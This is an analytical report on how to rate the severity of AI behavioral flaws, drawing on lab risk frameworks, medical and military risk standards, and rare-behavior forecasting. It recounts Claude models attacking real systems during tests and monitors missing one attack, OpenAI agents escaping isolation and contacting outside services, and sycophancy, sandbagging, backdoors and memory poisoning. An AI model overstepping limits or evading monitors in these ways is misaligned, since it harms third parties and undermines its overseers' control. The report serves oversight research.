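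The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has harm categories and severity scales. Gomez and colleagues used its categories in a set of rules for deciding which incidents need an international response. They graded severity separately in each category, with Level 4 meaning severe and Level 5 catastrophic. When they tried the rules on ten cases, five needed a full response, two needed an alert and three needed neither.

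One of the ten cases was psychological harm from chatbots. Each conversation fell below the threshold on its own, so the researchers assessed them as a group. They report that the group's severity triggered a full response, which requires Level 4. But they also report that no single category rated above Level 3 and that the scale has no rule for combining categories. The high rating therefore seems to rest on the researchers' judgment that several moderate harms amount to a severe one. This may be reasonable, but another team could use the same scale and rate the case Level 3.

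The rules also called for a full response to a case of poisoning. A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites published propaganda intended to enter AI training data. NewsGuard, a media-rating company, audited ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's narratives 33 percent of the time. That figure doesn't isolate the poisoning's effect rate, because a chatbot that searches the web could repeat the articles without having trained on them.

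There seems to be little published evidence on whether independent coders agree when they use the CSET or MIT schemes. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might make different judgment calls. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) argues that existing databases lack the common structure needed for consistent data, and proposes changes that include a new severity field. Small differences in severity between entries mean little until several coders have rated the same incidents.

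### Waiting for harm or reporting hazards

Requiring harm, like requiring stolen data in a bug bounty, gives others something to check and keeps out most trivial reports. But for a behavioral flaw, the people who can see the cause usually can't see the harm. OpenAI could read the model's answers and knew about the new reward signal, but it couldn't see what users did after they closed the app. Families and doctors could see someone deteriorate but knew nothing about the training. A duty that begins with confirmed harm may therefore start only when a lawsuit combines what the two groups know.

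Counting plausible harm solves this problem, but it also covers almost any chatbot that discusses health, since such a chatbot could plausibly contribute to an injury. The OECD's definition of a hazard also includes elements of a system's design, training and operating context, so a company could list hundreds of hazards in one product. The serious-hazard label narrows the list by how bad the harm could be but not by how likely it is, so a very unlikely death still qualifies if someone considers it plausible.

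Gomez and colleagues suggest requiring immediate reports for a short list of events, whether or not anyone has been hurt. They base this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. The requirement would apply only when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the harm. The GPT-4o update probably doesn't meet the probability condition, because most conversations with a flattering chatbot end harmlessly. That condition would also exclude many other behavioral flaws that rarely cause harm, even if they reached millions of people.

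Their other proposal suits behavioral flaws better. Banks expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer could track how often its model encourages users to do something dangerous, and report an abnormal increase. Under this approach, OpenAI could have reported the April update during its first weekend, without waiting for a user to be injured.

The approach requires a baseline and a measure of the right behavior, and in April 2025 OpenAI's release process did not measure sycophancy. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. They treat this as evidence of ongoing harm, but among roughly 700 million users, many would show such signs whatever the chatbot did. An increase after an update would be stronger evidence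 that the model was responsible. But if GPT-4o had been too agreeable since its first release, the baseline would already include the problem, and OpenAI would have to compare GPT-4o with a different model.

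## Laboratory risk tiers, and how a flaw enters them

The risk tiers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind grade what a model could do or how dangerous its use could be, not individual flaws. A flaw matters only indirectly, if it weakens a safeguard, makes a test unreliable or undermines the case for releasing a model. For example, OpenAI finished rolling out the update that made GPT-4o flatter users ten days after it adopted the current version of its safety framework. The framework almost certainly didn't apply, because it covers updates that could push a model over a capability threshold, and this one made the model more agreeable without making it more capable.

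### How three laboratories set their tiers

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, lists twelve developers that have published such policies. METR identifies capability thresholds as a common element, meaning points at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing such harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new way with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is rated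 High. A model that finds and exploits unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended critical systems, with no human help, is rated Critical.

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 Astra became the first model the company rated Critical, for its cybersecurity abilities.

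Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research. Anthropic describes catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, but gives no figure for it.

Earlier versions of the policy tied each capability level to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with recommendations for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument at each threshold that its models are safe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, because if careful developers paused while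 others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. It does commit to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has critical levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It does not quantify either kind of harm.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
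|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Harm in view | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Catastrophe, with no figure | Severe or significant harm, with no figures |
| Manipulation | Handled outside the framework | No threshold | Exploratory critical level |
| Misalignment | Extra safeguards for some High or Critical models | Its own threshold | Tracked level for models that could evade basic oversight |

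Google DeepMind's manipulation level comes closest to covering slanted advice. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts, resulting in additional expected harm on a severe scale. The change can build up over many interactions, so the level includes slow harm. Google DeepMind cites the "lower velocity of harm" as a reason not to demand very costly security, but it recommends the same security level for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks.

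However, this level is about people misusing a persuasive model, and the flattering GPT-4o update had no misuser.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, includes harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI argues there that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand.

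Anthropic's misalignment threshold explicitly covers delayed harm. It applies to systems with enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to plausibly carry out sabotage, deliberately or inadvertently, that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. In the near term, Anthropic is mainly concerned about models used inside AI companies, which could influence how their successors are trained and tested. Such sabotage would be a behavioral flaw with an extreme outcome. Anthropic also notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. A flaw is therefore more severe under this threshold if it is hard to detect, even though that would make it less likely to earn a reward in a bug bounty.

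### The "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion

OpenAI tracks an area only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not achievable with the tools of about 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI defines the last as an outcome whose severe harms, once it happens, "are immediately felt, or are inevitable" because no feasible remedy exists.

This wording still appears to be in force. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework, but it applied the framework to Astra in September.

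Because of the "or", a gradual harm can qualify if nobody could feasibly repair it. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly for this reason, because it considers a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI abilities potentially irremediable. A gradual harm that people could repair does not qualify, however large it is.

The boundary is unclear because the definition doesn't specify whether an "outcome" is a single instance of harm or the accumulated total. Suppose a flaw in an assistant with 700 million users causes three extra deaths a year for every million of them. That is 2,100 deaths a year, enough to count as severe. Each death is immediate and permanent, so the harm is irremediable if the outcome is a single death. But the total builds up over a year, and the company could stop it growing by withdrawing the model, so if the outcome is the yearly total, most of the harm is preventable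 once someone notices the pattern.

Such a flaw faces obstacles besides the fifth criterion. People received dangerous advice in 2021 too, so OpenAI would have to decide whether the assistant's scale made the harm net new. OpenAI also uses the criteria to select capabilities to track, and a tendency to give bad advice isn't a capability. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked capabilities, it cited its definition of severe harm and didn't mention speed.

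Singling out sudden and irreparable harms makes sense because a company can learn from a slow, repairable harm and correct it, but may get no second chance after an engineered pandemic. This reasoning depends on someone noticing the slow harm, and the victims of a behavioral flaw may never notice it.

### Three ways a flaw can matter to a tier

A flaw can weaken a safeguard that a tier requires. Suppose poisoned training data gives a model a backdoor that switches off its refusals when a secret phrase appears. The backdoor does limited damage in a model too weak to help anyone build a weapon, but in a model rated High for biological abilities, it defeats a protection that made the release acceptable. OpenAI commits to reviewing whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. The accidental grading of models' reasoning could matter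 in the same way, because it may have weakened a monitor.

A flaw's importance therefore depends partly on the model's tier. A CVSS base score can't reflect this, because it describes the flaw regardless of what the model could help an attacker do. A laboratory could rate the backdoor by how much of the required protection it removes, and for how many users.

A flaw can also make an evaluation misleading. Laboratories decide whether a model has reached a threshold largely by testing it. If a training mistake teaches the model to perform worse when it recognizes a test, which is called sandbagging, the laboratory may place it below a threshold it has crossed. OpenAI's approach is to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. A hidden backdoor causes a similar problem, because tests without the trigger miss the behavior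 it activates.

Finally, a flaw can change the argument for releasing a model. Google DeepMind considers how often related events have happened and how severe they were, and asks for stronger safeguards if misuse or misalignment looks likely. Anthropic's risk reports must cover each model's behavior as well as its abilities, then explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. For training, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and its guidelines cover investigations of misalignment incidents.

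A trained-in preference for Relecloud probably wouldn't matter in any of these ways. It doesn't help anyone build a weapon, distort a capability test or suggest that the model would sabotage its developer. It could cost customers a lot of money without affecting any tier. The laboratory should still worry about how the preference got in, because someone who can poison training data to promote a product may also be able to poison it for more harmful purposes.

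### Claude's attacks on real systems

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company announced three on July 30, after an automated search of about 141,000 test records. It found the fourth in August. Anthropic's later assessment shows how a laboratory judges the severity of a model's conduct without a fixed scale.

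The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, as is standard in such tests.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, copied user data, and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after it could not abort its task.

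In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes the conduct to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

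Much of the evidence came from rerunning the models from partway through the original records, sometimes after changing the information they saw. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, its behavior barely changed, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

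The research model had stopped by itself in the original incident, but in most reruns it kept attacking. A rater who looked only at the original outcome would have underestimated the flaw. Repeated runs give something closer to an effect rate, though only for that situation.

Anthropic calls the incidents serious but gives several reasons for not rating them higher:

- The models stayed within a narrow scope and kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given.
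- Each run involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents.
- Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions.
- The behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack.
- Released products have safeguards that these tests lacked.

The first three reasons concern the models' aims and methods, so they are more relevant to future danger than to the damage done. The scope was narrow only in the goal. Mythos 5 was pursuing one exercise, but its package reached 15 unrelated systems. The last two reasons concern likelihood, which is part of risk but not of severity. All five are relevant to a decision about releasing a model, but they do little to lessen the harm to an organization whose records were deleted.

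A lack of wider goals is also weaker reassurance than it might seem, because agents that each pursue a limited task can do more damage together than any could alone. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents turned an internal file service into a message board, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Anthropic's incidents involved no cooperation between agents, but each test gave the task to only one copy of Claude.

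Anthropic's reasons for its severity judgment cover only the four incidents described here, not a separate one that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to assess the records of that incident too.

Anthropic's incidents affect the case for its models in all three ways. They changed the evidence about how the models behave. They showed that the audits before release had missed misalignment of this severity, partly because no earlier test had mixed signs of simulation and reality in an exercise with no permitted solution. They also exposed a weak safeguard. When Anthropic ran new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably.

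Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The lower rate may therefore reflect better behavior, and the 30 percent may overstate how often they would do this to a real target.

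Anthropic has given METR wide access to investigate all four incidents independently. Outside review is particularly useful here because Anthropic built the models and is also judging the severity, and its first account was too favorable.

### The search for a published severity scale

No laboratory seems to have published a full severity scale for misbehavior by its agents. OpenAI's internal incident response plan includes a procedure for determining severity, but the public description doesn't list the levels.

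The nearest equivalent is an alert rule that OpenAI described in August 2026. If its monitoring system detects that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule can apply before any damage occurs, but it depends on the model crossing a visible boundary, such as by accessing the internet without authorization, and an agent that quietly favors one supplier doesn't do that.

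A later case suggests an alert doesn't always lead to a quick stop. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of OpenAI's account, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. Either the alert wasn't in the top category or the response was slower than the August rule allows. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

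OpenAI now investigates safeguard failures whether or not they cause harm, according to the same summary. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides. This company policy is closer to hazard reporting than most legal duties are, but OpenAI can change it.

Anthropic's assessment uses colors, from green to red, to rate how worrying particular behaviors were in three of the incidents. Anthropic describes these ratings as subjective. Its researchers also searched about 481 million records and reported no other cases of "similar or worse severity". Without a published scale, outsiders can't tell what a slightly less severe case would look like, or how many such cases the search found.

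### Deciding in advance, and what the thresholds miss

The main argument for tiers is that a laboratory decides what it must do before it has a valuable model waiting for release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, the company concluded it couldn't rule out critical abilities in Astra. OpenAI then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, weeks before it confirmed the rating. Uncertainty was enough to trigger this duty, whereas bug bounties usually require the reporter to demonstrate a problem.

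The tiers only partly explain what OpenAI did that month. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI attributes the slowdown to both the Astra findings and the Hugging Face break-in, and says it needs an approach that extends beyond the current framework.

Vague wording can also weaken duties set in advance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards at the High level. Laboratories can rewrite the duties too. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", and that the changes divided experts. Anthropic defends its own rewrite by saying that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid for future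 models. That may be true, but requiring a "strong" argument leaves much more room for judgment than requiring a fixed list of controls.

A more basic objection is that the thresholds miss small harms that add up. If a flaw costs each of 700 million users $300 a year, the total is $210 billion, on the scale that OpenAI defines as severe harm. But the flaw gives the model no dangerous new ability, and no single loss would attract attention. OpenAI's legal-compliance framework sets a much lower threshold, similar to California's, but that threshold too applies to a single incident.

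The laboratories can reply that tiers were never meant to cover everything. OpenAI says its other safety work addresses many risks below its definition of severe harm, and that the high threshold keeps attention on the worst ones. If every harmful tendency triggered the same duties as a bioweapons risk, staff would have less time for the bioweapons risk. The reply is convincing only if the other safety work also has clear rules. In April 2025 it had no clear rules for sycophancy, though OpenAI has since made several behavioral problems grounds for blocking a launch.

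Google DeepMind's tracked levels could cover lesser harms without treating them as catastrophes. So far they apply only to weapons, misalignment and AI research, not to manipulation. A tracked level for harmful advice would need a threshold based on how many decisions the model changes and how much harm those changes do, and a laboratory would have to estimate both before release.

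## Estimating a delayed, occasional harm: a worked rating

A rater can estimate the harm from a behavioral flaw by multiplying a few quantities, such as how many people it reaches and how often it changes a decision. In the illustrative case below, a planted memory changes only 2 percent of the relevant decisions but causes harm 120 times in 60 days. Engineers have used similar arithmetic on weapons and medical devices for decades. The main difficulty is finding numbers for these quantities.

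### Two probabilities in medical devices

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Its companion guidance, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished as *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), describes a way to split the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, meaning someone is exposed to the danger. P2 is the probability that the situation then causes harm.

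The guidance gives the example of an insulated wire under a device's cover. Four things have to happen before the user is exposed to 220 volts: the insulation cracks (probability 0.01), it falls off the wire (0.1), the user turns the device on (0.1) and the user removes the cover (0.1). Multiplying these gives a P1 of 1 in 100,000. P2 is 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death, so the overall probability of death is 1 in 100 million.

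A planted memory fits this pattern. The hazardous situation is a user reading a slanted recommendation, and P1 combines the three steps that Pulipaka and colleagues described: the assistant stores the memory, retrieves it and acts on it. P2 is the probability that the user follows the advice and is worse off as a result. Nassi and colleagues' grid doesn't include P2, so its raters in effect set P2 to 0 or 1.

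If a rater can estimate only one of the two probabilities, the guidance's cautious approach is to set the other to 1. This helps when the resulting risk is still clearly negligible, or when the known probability is so high that the risk clearly needs reducing. If nobody can estimate the probability of harm at all, the rater should judge the risk by severity alone. The guidance lists software failure and sabotage among the cases where probabilities are hard to estimate, and many AI flaws involve one or the other. It also tells manufacturers to keep probability out of their severity levels.

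The split between P1 and P2 has a practical advantage for a hosted AI assistant, because the vendor can measure P1 and the customer knows more about P2. However, Dan O'Leary calls the split "pedagogical and not practical" in *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), a discussion on a forum for regulatory specialists, and the guidance doesn't require it.

ISO 14971 can be applied to chatbots only by analogy. ISO (2026) published guidance in June on applying the standard to machine learning, but the guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI.

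### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of the ways each part of a system can fail. A US military standard, *MIL-STD-1629A* (1980), has analysts trace each failure's effect on the part itself, on the next level up and on the whole system. CVSS has no comparable rule for how far to follow the consequences.

The standard then combines four quantities into a criticality number:

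C = β × α × λ × t

λ is how often the part fails per hour, and *t* is how many hours it operates. α is the share of its failures that are of the kind in question, and β is the probability that such a failure leads to the loss. Suppose a valve fails once in 10,000 hours and operates for 1,000 hours, 30 percent of its failures are jams, and half of all jams end the mission. The criticality number is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.015, so analysts would expect 1.5 lost missions in every 100.

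Analysts calculate this number separately for each severity category so that many minor failures don't look like a catastrophe. According to the standard, the numbers are based on subjective judgments and should be used only to indicate relative priorities.

Hospitals and carmakers have used a simpler version. A team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains why this is mathematically unsound. Like AIVSS scores, these scores are ordinal. They rank failures without measuring how far apart they are, so their product has no clear meaning.

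Shebl and colleagues also summarize an earlier critique by Bowles. Multiplying the three scores can produce only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and some of these, such as 60, can come from 24 different combinations. In an example from Quality Digest (2020), one failure scores 10 for severity, 8 for probability and 3 for detection, while another scores 3, 8 and 10. Both products are 240, but the first failure can kill a customer and the second is a minor annoyance.

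In its 2019 handbook, the car industry replaced the risk priority number with tables that assign an "action priority" to each combination of scores, according to AIAG (2019), the US trade group that published the handbook with its German counterpart. The tables give severity the most weight, then occurrence, then detection.

Shebl and colleagues also tested FMEA in two English hospitals, where teams analyzed how staff used two antibiotics. The researchers compared the results with 22 incidents from the hospitals' database. The teams had not listed nine of them, and seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem. The teams' severity scores were also much higher than those in the incident reports, but the reports are incomplete, so they don't prove the scores wrong. A team that lists an AI system's possible failures from memory could also overlook a common one, as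 these experienced professionals did.

### A formula for expected harm

The military formula avoids the problem with ordinal scores because it multiplies rates and probabilities. The formula below applies the same idea to behavioral flaws. It is an original synthesis of these methods and of the quantities that the earlier cases called for, not a published standard:

**Expected harm = people exposed × chance the flaw takes hold × relevant decisions before removal × effect rate × chance a changed decision does harm × loss per harm**

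"People exposed" means everyone the flaw could reach, such as everyone who clicks a link that plants a memory. In that example, the flaw takes hold if the assistant stores the memory. Relevant decisions are counted per person. Multiplying the first three quantities gives the total exposure. The fifth quantity is P2. The loss per harm can be in dollars, injuries or any other unit, as long as the rater doesn't mix units in one total.

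Only the loss per harm measures severity. The other quantities determine how many harms to expect, so the product measures risk. A flaw that is hard to notice stays in place longer, so detectability already affects the number of decisions before removal and has no factor of its own.

Here is the calculation for a planted memory that favors a particular company's products. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

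| Quantity | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 100,000 | 100,000 people |
| Chance the memory takes hold | 20% | 20,000 affected users |
| Relevant decisions per user in 60 days | 30 | 600,000 decisions |
| Effect rate | 2% | 12,000 changed decisions |
| Chance a changed decision does harm | 1% | 120 harms |
| Average loss per harm | $500 | $60,000 |

A 2 percent effect rate adds up because each affected user makes 30 relevant decisions. The chance that all 30 are unaffected is 0.98^30, or about 55 percent, so each affected user has about a 45 percent chance of at least one changed decision.

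That figure assumes the effect occurs at random. If the memory instead changed every relevant decision for 2 percent of the affected users and none for the rest, there would still be 12,000 changed decisions, but they would all fall on 400 people. A rater who knows only the average effect rate can't tell these two cases apart, so it helps to record how the rate varies between users.

The time to removal matters as much as the effect rate. If the vendor deletes the memory after 6 days, and users make decisions at a steady pace, each affected user makes only 3 relevant decisions in that time. The total falls to 1,200 changed decisions and 12 harms. Leaving the memory in place for 60 days but cutting the effect rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would give the same totals.

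A bug bounty that requires an attack to work at least half the time, as OpenAI's does for some prompt injections, would reject this flaw. Storage succeeds 20 percent of the time and the effect appears in 2 percent of decisions, so the flaw fails whichever step the reviewer counts. In a test of ten relevant decisions, the chance of seeing the effect in five or more would be less than one in a million. A flaw that works every time but affects only 1,000 people, who each make one relevant decision, would pass. With the same 1 percent chance of harm, it would cause 10 harms, a twelfth as many as the rejected flaw.

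The formula can also show where a fix would help. Nagaraja and Bahsi divide controls into those that keep an attacker from gaining a foothold, those that make the attack itself harder, and those that limit the damage. For a planted memory, the vendor could require consent before the assistant stores anything, show the user which memories influenced an answer, or require a second person to approve large purchases. Each would lower a different quantity in the table.

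### Measuring the effect rate

A single test can't establish a 2 percent effect rate. If the assistant never recommended the company without the planted memory, a tester would need 149 runs with the memory planted for a 95 percent chance of seeing the effect at least once.

In most cases, an unaffected assistant would also recommend the company some of the time, so the tester has to compare the two assistants on the same tasks. If the unaffected assistant recommends the company 10 percent of the time and the affected one 12 percent, the tester needs about 3,800 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

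The tasks should resemble what users ask. Thousands of runs on one question measure the effect rate for that question precisely but reveal little about others. Questions that steer toward the planted subject will overestimate the rate in ordinary use. The rater can still use that rate if they count only decisions of that kind as relevant.

A test may also find nothing. In that case, the rule of three, a standard statistical approximation, puts the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the flaw's rate at about 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of independent runs. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be close to 1 percent, because a flaw with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of not appearing in 300 runs.

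In the example, an effect rate of 1 percent would still change 6,000 decisions and lead to 60 harms. To lower the upper limit to one expected harm, the tester would need about 18,000 runs with no observed effect.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that didn't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects and how long they followed the patients. Both questions apply to a planted memory, because a test that ends after one conversation can't detect an effect that starts in the next. In a small test, the rule can make a side effect nobody saw seem more common than it is, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. Ten clean runs give an upper limit of about 30 percent (the approximation is rough for so few runs), and that limit is high mainly because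 the test was small.

### Forecasting behavior that tests rarely show

Some behaviors are too rare to measure in a few hundred tests but still occur when millions of people use a model. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate how often such behaviors happen.

A model's answers to the same query can vary, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each query would produce a particular bad behavior. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but a few were much larger, and the largest grew predictably as the researchers added queries. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities from a small test, on a mathematically transformed scale, and extended it to predict the highest probability among a larger number of queries.

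When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a behavior will probably appear after release, but much less useful for estimating total harm, because a tenfold error would turn 120 harms into 12 or 1,200. The researchers assumed that queries after release would resemble those in the test, and they did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

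In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that judging a model by one answer per request can be misleading. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. Qwen2.5-7B had the same rate in the single-answer test, but its rate with 10,000 samples was lower, at 63.9 percent.

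Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighting each answer they collect by how likely the original model was to produce it. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would miss such a behavior about 95 percent of the time. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer could use it but an outside bug reporter usually couldn't. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a tester should vary the wording of each question as well as repeat it.

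*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method outsiders can use because it needs only the model's answers. The program generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behavior, varies them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the prompts tested at each of three thresholds pass, behavior beyond the last threshold has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations per estimate and included two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

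They measured excessively long answers and, in the open models, repetitive text. They also caution that their probabilities apply to the artificial prompts the program generates and don't estimate how often users would see the behavior. A rater can use these probabilities to compare two models on the same prompts, but not as the effect rate in the formula.

OpenAI's approach is closer to what the formula requires. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next response. Their paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argues that most tests reveal little about how often misbehavior will occur, because they cover too few situations, don't represent real use and are easy for a model to recognize as tests.

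The researchers tried this on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at data from real use. AlgeriaTech reports that the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and some by a factor of about 10. The method can't reliably detect behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. It also revealed that GPT-5.1 secretly used a browser tool as a calculator, a problem nobody had been looking for.

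A vendor could adapt this method to a planted memory by replaying past conversations with and without the memory and comparing the answers. This would measure the effect rate and how often the memory's subject comes up. It would work less well for a backdoor, because past conversations are unlikely to contain the trigger.

### When attackers can try again

The chance that an attack succeeds at least once rises with the number of attempts. In the example, one link has a 20 percent chance of planting the memory. If everyone encountered five such links, each with an independent 20 percent chance, 67 percent of people would end up with the planted memory, and the expected number of harms would rise from 120 to about 403.

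In practice the chances differ between targets. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied this for jailbreaks. They estimated how the success probability varied across harmful requests and used the result to predict success over many attempts:

success after *N* attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success after *n* attempts) × (*n* ÷ *N*)^α

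α describes how quickly the remaining requests give way. If 60 percent of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts about 84 percent within 1,000. In their experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts from 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Rankings also changed with the number of attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

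*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite standard, counting an attack as successful only if every attempt works. An attack that works 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 1 in 10 million chance of succeeding all ten times.

One successful attempt is enough for the storage step, because an attacker needs to plant a memory only once. Requiring every attempt to succeed tests reliability, which matters to an attacker who has one chance. For the effect rate, the rater instead needs the average share of decisions that change, because a planted memory does more damage each time it changes a decision.

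### Objections to the calculation

The formula can make guesses, such as the 1 percent chance that a changed decision does harm, look like measurements. Under the ISO guidance, a qualitative judgment by experts is preferable to a highly uncertain number. A rater should therefore enter ranges. Suppose the chance of taking hold is between 10 and 40 percent, the effect rate between 1 and 4 percent, and the chance of harm between 0.2 and 5 percent. The lowest values together give 6 harms, and the highest give 2,400.

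The three values are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If they vary independently and each has a 90 percent chance of lying within its range, the total has a 90 percent chance of lying between about 18 and 790 harms. This calculation uses lognormal distributions, which make doubling and halving equally likely. The middle value is still 120, but the average is about 230 because a few very bad possibilities raise it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the chance of harm, so the rater would learn more by asking users what they did with the advice than by running another thousand tests.

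Comparisons between flaws can be more reliable than estimates of their total harm. In Yang and colleagues' tests, planted text influenced nearly three times as many later tasks with A-MEM as with Graphiti. If the two systems have similar users and the same planted text, the expected harm is also nearly three times as high with A-MEM, however likely or severe the harm from each influenced task is.

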